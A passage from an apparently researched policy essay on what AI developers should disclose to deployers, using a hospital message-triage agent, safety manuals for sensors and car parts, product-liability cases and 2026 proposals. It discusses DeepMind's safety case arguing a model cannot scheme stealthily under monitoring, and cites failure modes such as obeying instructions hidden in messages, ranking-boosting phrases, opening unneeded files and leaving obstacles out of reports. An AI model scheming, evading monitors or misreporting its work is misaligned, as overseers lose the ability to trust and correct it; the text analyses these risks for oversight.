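| EU Article 13 | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for products | Instructions covering accuracy, foreseeable dangers and sometimes particular groups |
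| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027; court stay on enforcement reported in June | Technical documentation from the developer |
| US rule on health-record software | Began in 2025; repeal proposed in December 2025 | Facts about predictive tools that come with the software |
| EU Article 4 | In force, but weaker since July 2026 | Staff with some training, though perhaps no training for the board |
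| EU Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed with Article 13 | Overseers who can understand, overrule and stop the agent |
| EU Article 27 | Postponed to December 2027 | A written assessment of whom the agent may harm, possibly by the supplier |

Only Article 13, and the federal software rule if it survives and covers the agent, would require anyone to tell the board how accurate the agent is. Even then, the supplier would report results from its own tests, not from the hospital's inbox.

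### How regulators check compliance

None of these rules requires anyone to check whether the people who approve a system understand it. EU investment law at least requires a firm to ask a customer what she knows before selling her a complex product without advice, but the supplier of a triage agent doesn't have to ask the hospital board what it knows about such systems.

Regulators mostly check documents, because documents are easier to check than understanding. An official in California can see whether a developer has published its risk assessment, and an auditor in Illinois will be able to compare what the developer does with what the law requires. In Europe, a national authority could ask the hospital for the name of the agent's overseer, but would find it harder to tell whether she is competent. The privacy association IAPP says organisations tend to point to an organisational chart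 and assume this is enough.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office stronger powers. Its inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal its offices and ask staff to explain facts or documents orally or in writing. They can also order the company to give them access to its AI system. To make a company cooperate, the office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

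Asking an engineer to explain a safety document would test her understanding in much the same way as the tests Barrett and colleagues devised. But the AI Office's powers here apply mainly when the same company or group made both the model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. They cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group. A hospital that bought its agent from a supplier would answer to a national authority instead. AI in medical devices is outside this part of the AI Office's remit, even when one company made both the model and the system.

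According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on new general-purpose models only in 2026 and must wait until 2027 to enforce them on older models. For the next year, a European hospital that wants to know how often its agent misses an urgent message will have to ask for that figure in its contract or count the misses itself.

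## What a stronger duty to inform deployers would contain

In Barrett and colleagues' trial, the fictional robot maker RobotCorp started with more information than most hospitals will get, because Google DeepMind had argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues eventually kept that safety case only as a minor supporting argument in RobotCorp's own safety case, and they planned to remove it entirely.

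### Why a customer could not use Google's safety case

DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be both exceptionally stealthy and aware of its own situation to do severe harm, and that Gemini had done too poorly on tests of these abilities. This argument only works if somebody is monitoring the model, because a model that nobody checks doesn't need stealth. At Google, the company's own staff and systems monitor it. A customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", as Barrett and colleagues put it, so RobotCorp would get the model without those staff and systems.

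DeepMind had also ruled out only harms far bigger than RobotCorp could tolerate. It hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and had written elsewhere that this was for society to decide. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore had to choose a definition when they reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They settled on losses of more than $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, so its robots could do almost a hundred times that much damage without contradicting DeepMind's claim. A threshold that high would be even less useful to the hospital, and California's definition of a catastrophe has the same problem.

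The safety case also contained unanswered objections, some listed by DeepMind and others found by the reviewers. For example, DeepMind claimed that employees under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers pointed to two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when bad code sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike accident passes the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but one counterexample is enough to disprove DeepMind's claim.

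In fairness, DeepMind wrote the safety case about using the model inside Google, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had guided a real decision or was only research. They also praised DeepMind for publishing it. But customers have no better safety case to use, because frontier developers don't offer ones written for customers, according to Barrett and colleagues.

### The component safety case

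Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a component safety case with each frontier model. It would cover only the model, and a buyer could build it into the safety case for a whole system. The component safety case would have three parts.

| Part | What the developer would supply | A possible example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of safe use | The assumptions behind the developer's safety claim, and what the buyer must do to keep them true | Someone must read every message within a day, whatever its rank |
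| Known failure modes | The ways the model fails, how likely each is, and how it could be attacked or scheme | The model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a message |
| Usable test data | Results for one exact version and set-up, in a form that helps the buyer plan safeguards | How often this version, with access to records, opens files it doesn't need |

The hospital would learn from the test data how capable an opponent to plan for. It needs stronger protection for its records if the model is good at getting around access controls than if the model usually stops when blocked.

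The most useful component safety case would show that the model can't do serious harm anywhere, whether or not anybody is watching. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers soon won't be able to show this for the most capable models. A developer could argue that its model is so well aligned that it won't do harm anywhere, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such safety case. So for now each buyer must build its own safeguards and show that they work, and a component safety case would only make this easier. The conditions of safe use might help a board most, because the board would learn from them which precautions become its responsibility when it buys the model.

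### Safety manuals for sensors and car parts

Buyers of safety equipment have had documents like this for years. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve before a tank overflows. Anyone who claims that a part, for instance a level sensor, complies with it must supply a safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why. The maker knows how the sensor fails but has never seen the plant, while the plant's designers know the tank and the maintenance crew but not the inside of the sensor. Knowledge is split in much the same way between an AI developer and a hospital that uses its system.

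The manual must describe each way the sensor can fail and how often, the conditions it can withstand, the maintenance it needs, any functions that nobody should rely on for safety, and how to report failures to the maker. The maker must also support its claims with evidence.

Some of the Association's advice would improve most system cards. It points out that a maker can't call a failure safe or dangerous without knowing what the part is for. A valve that sticks shut may be harmless on a fuel line and disastrous on a cooling pipe. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous bacteria may protect the public in one setting and delay an injured laboratory worker's message in another. The Association also warns that engineers can predict failure rates only to within an order of magnitude, so quoting them to two or three decimal places is misleading. A supplier that says its agent misses 4.87 per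 cent of urgent messages should give a range instead.

For software, the standard puts less emphasis on failure rates than on the programmers' assumptions and the safe state, the state the software falls back to when something goes wrong. The agent's safe state could be a return to the old queue, in order of arrival. A frontier model is software too, but it gets some fraction of its answers wrong, so its manual would also need failure rates.

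The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, allows companies to make a part for no particular car, which it calls a "safety element out of context". The maker has to write down its assumptions about the rest of the car, and the carmaker has to check that they are true. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, treat this as a contract in which the maker guarantees certain behaviour if its assumptions hold. They tried the idea on software that moves the lifting arms of two construction machines to a preset position. Some guarantees held for every machine, while others, such as accuracy, could depend on the machine. An AI developer could likewise guarantee to every customer that the model accepts messages up to a certain length, but guarantee a level of accuracy only for messages in English.

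Buyers have to make sure the assumptions hold. One manual from the chip maker Microchip requires them to fulfil every assumption it lists. The first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when an assumption goes unchecked. It destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because engineers had reused guidance software from the slower Ariane 4 without checking that it could handle the higher speed.

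The comparison is limited because no developer could describe every use of a frontier model. The Association says that more flexible parts need more detailed manuals, and a frontier model may be the most flexible part ever sold. Still, a developer could describe the common uses and say plainly that it hasn't examined the rest.

### Testing the model, and testing the documents

If a manual has to report only known failures, a developer can report less by testing less. A duty to test would close this loophole, and American asbestos law already contains such a duty. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and must test it, and that more dangerous products require more research. This fits Dougherty's view that the person asking for consent must disclose what she should have known as well as what she knew.

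The court's rule doesn't specify what a general-purpose model should be tested for. One reasonable version would tie the duty to the uses the developer markets the model for. A developer that markets to hospitals should test the model on patients' messages, including those in broken English. The hospital would still have to test the agent on messages from its own patients.

Developers could also test their documents on real readers. Drug companies in the European Union already have to do this with the leaflets they put in medicine packets. Under the European Commission's guideline, testers question 20 people, and at least 16 must be able to find and understand the answer to each question. A developer could cheaply try its manual on 20 hospital managers. If six of them misunderstood the 95 per cent figure, the developer would have to explain that figure better. This duty follows from the standard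 view and from Bromwich and Millum's demand that researchers allow for known misunderstandings. Passing such a test would show that most readers can understand the manual, but a particular board may still not have understood it.

### Telling deployers when something changes

Research ethics requires investigators to go back to participants when new risks emerge, and a developer could have a similar duty to its customers. RobotCorp's safety case covered a named version of the model for three months. If the company switched to a new version, the agent was no longer allowed to add code to the product until somebody rechecked the safety case. A hospital could adopt the same rule, but only if the developer gave notice of the change and kept the old version running while the hospital tested the new one.

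Developers would also need to say what changes would invalidate a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that some of the abilities DeepMind wanted its model to lack, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to create abilities that would undermine its safety case.

### Refusing to sell to people who don't understand

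The strictest duty would be to withhold the model from deployers who can't show that they understand it. This duty rests on Bloomfield's idea that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their understanding, and on the argument that people who decide for others need to understand more.

Medicine has a precedent. In the United States, doctors who want to prescribe certain fast-acting fentanyl products to outpatients have had to read training material and pass a test, because these drugs can kill patients whose bodies aren't used to opioids. But Rollman and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that, going by insurance claims, at least a third of the patients who received the drugs weren't used to opioids, so many doctors seem to have prescribed them to the wrong people despite passing the test.

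This duty would also give a private company a say in how a hospital runs, and the company would make money each time it let a customer pass. A milder rule would let the agent do more as the hospital showed that it understood more. A board that couldn't explain how the agent fails could still use it to suggest a ranking of messages, while nurses read every message the day it arrived. The agent's access to records could wait until the board could answer questions about that access.

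### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The developer owes all these duties to the deployer. Whether the developer must also warn patients is a separate question. Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, a company that sells a prescription drug normally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a woman who lost her sight after taking chloroquine. The company lost because it hadn't adequately warned doctors.

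The doctrine makes sense because a doctor can understand a technical warning, knows the patient, and can weigh the risk for her in particular. Courts have made exceptions where this isn't so:

- In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas clinic gave a baby a polio vaccine without a doctor's involvement, and the baby caught polio. The court held that the company should have made sure that a warning reached the parents.
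- In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), a Massachusetts court required the maker of a contraceptive pill to warn women directly, partly because they took an active part in the choice and seldom saw the doctor afterwards. The leaflet had mentioned blood clots in the brain but not the word "stroke".
- In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a company rely on doctors alone after it had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women.

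A developer would probably like to treat the hospital as its learned intermediary, but the hospital's board is a poor substitute for a doctor. It isn't trained to judge AI models and doesn't make decisions about individual patients. It approves the agent once, and the software then ranks 2,000 messages a week. That looks more like a vaccination clinic than a doctor's surgery. A doctor who reads the ranked list has the necessary training, but the delay has already happened by the time she opens the woman's message.

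*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot, comes closer. The Washington Supreme Court held that the robot's maker had to warn the hospital that bought it, and that warning the surgeon wasn't enough. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot, so it needs to know the dangers too. By the same reasoning, a developer that sent its manual to the nurses would still have to warn the board that decides how many nurses check the list.

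The related sophisticated-user defence excuses a seller from warning people who should already know about a danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued because heating a refrigerant had produced a toxic gas. California's highest court ruled against him because technicians with his training could reasonably be expected to know of the danger. A hospital should know by now that language models sometimes make things up, so a developer might not have to warn it about that. But the hospital could not be expected to know that a particular version tends to leave obstacles out of its reports.

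In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the same court considered an asbestos supplier that had sold to a large manufacturer that knew a lot about asbestos. The court said that a supplier may leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn others only if the supplier actually relies on the buyer to do so and that reliance is reasonable. This is probably the best model for AI. A developer could leave patients' safety to a hospital if it had good reason to think that the hospital understood the risks and would act on them. A developer that had asked the hospital nothing before the sale would have no such reason.

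### Objections to telling deployers more

Developers will say that some of this information is a trade secret. According to the 61508 Association, safety engineers handle this by having an independent assessor examine the confidential design and giving buyers a manual with what they need to use the part safely. A review of DeepMind's safety case suggested something similar, in which a developer says openly that further evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted outsiders. A hospital can learn how often the model fails without seeing the training methods, but it has to trust the assessor. The Association warns that anyone may issue a safety certificate, with or without a proper assessment.

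A list of failure modes could also help attackers. If the manual listed a phrase that moves a message to the top, patients would soon use it. The developer could leave out the phrase but tell the hospital that such phrases exist, roughly how often they work, and that a nurse should check any message that seems to be ranked oddly high. Secrecy wouldn't protect the hospital for long, because patients can experiment freely with the portal. The objection is much stronger for instructions that would help someone use the model to make a weapon, but a hospital doesn't need those.

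Ben-Shahar and Schneider would object that boards already have too much to read. They are right about the system card, and adding a component safety case could make things worse. But most of the safety case is for the engineers who build the agent, not the board. The supplier could use it to write a few pages for the hospital and test them on readers. Those pages would start with the conditions of safe use, such as "someone must read every message within a day", which a board can act on without understanding the evidence behind them.

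Small hospitals may not have the resources for any of this. Reviewing DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about four months of full-time work. If a thousand hospitals each did the same for a new model, the reviews would take more than 300 years of full-time work, and most would reach similar conclusions. That is a good reason to have developers and outside reviewers do the work common to all hospitals once. Each hospital would still have to check that the conditions of safe use hold on its own wards, and a hospital without the resources for even that probably can't use the agent safely.

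The hardest objection to answer is that developers could use conditions of safe use to blame deployers. A developer might write that a doctor must check every ranking. Few hospitals would do it, since it would defeat the purpose of the agent, and after a death the developer could point to the manual. A manual should therefore include only conditions that the developer has seen ordinary customers meet. The rule in *Webb* would also help, because a developer that knows most customers ignore a condition can't reasonably rely on them to follow it. Some blame should still fall on deployers. If the developer says that someone must read the bottom of the list every day and the board cancels that shift to save money, the board is at fault.

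### The proposals of 2026

Most recent American proposals focus more on what developers must tell governments and outside evaluators than on what they must tell customers. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. They would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The thresholds would exempt small developers, and the four risks do not include problems such as a message left at the bottom of an inbox.

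In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole field. Evaluators with an employee's access could give a board a much better reason to defer to a developer than a sales presentation does. But they would examine the model rather than the hospital, and none of the five principles requires developers to tell customers how to use a model safely.

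In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that California's law provides transparency but that "mere transparency is insufficient". The group's own framework of October 2026 would nevertheless add a requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). This could matter to deployers because Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI system might influence the evidence for its own safety. A hospital that receives a component safety case should therefore want to know whether the model helped to write it.

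Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics agree that regulation is necessary but distrust the person proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same worry applies to a component safety case, because the company that writes it also profits from selling the component. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend outside review for this reason, and a hospital should probably give little weight to a component safety case that only its author has checked.

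Congress may take up the question soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they could pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it. To help deployers as well as regulators, Congress could start by requiring developers to publish the conditions under which they believe their models are safe to use.
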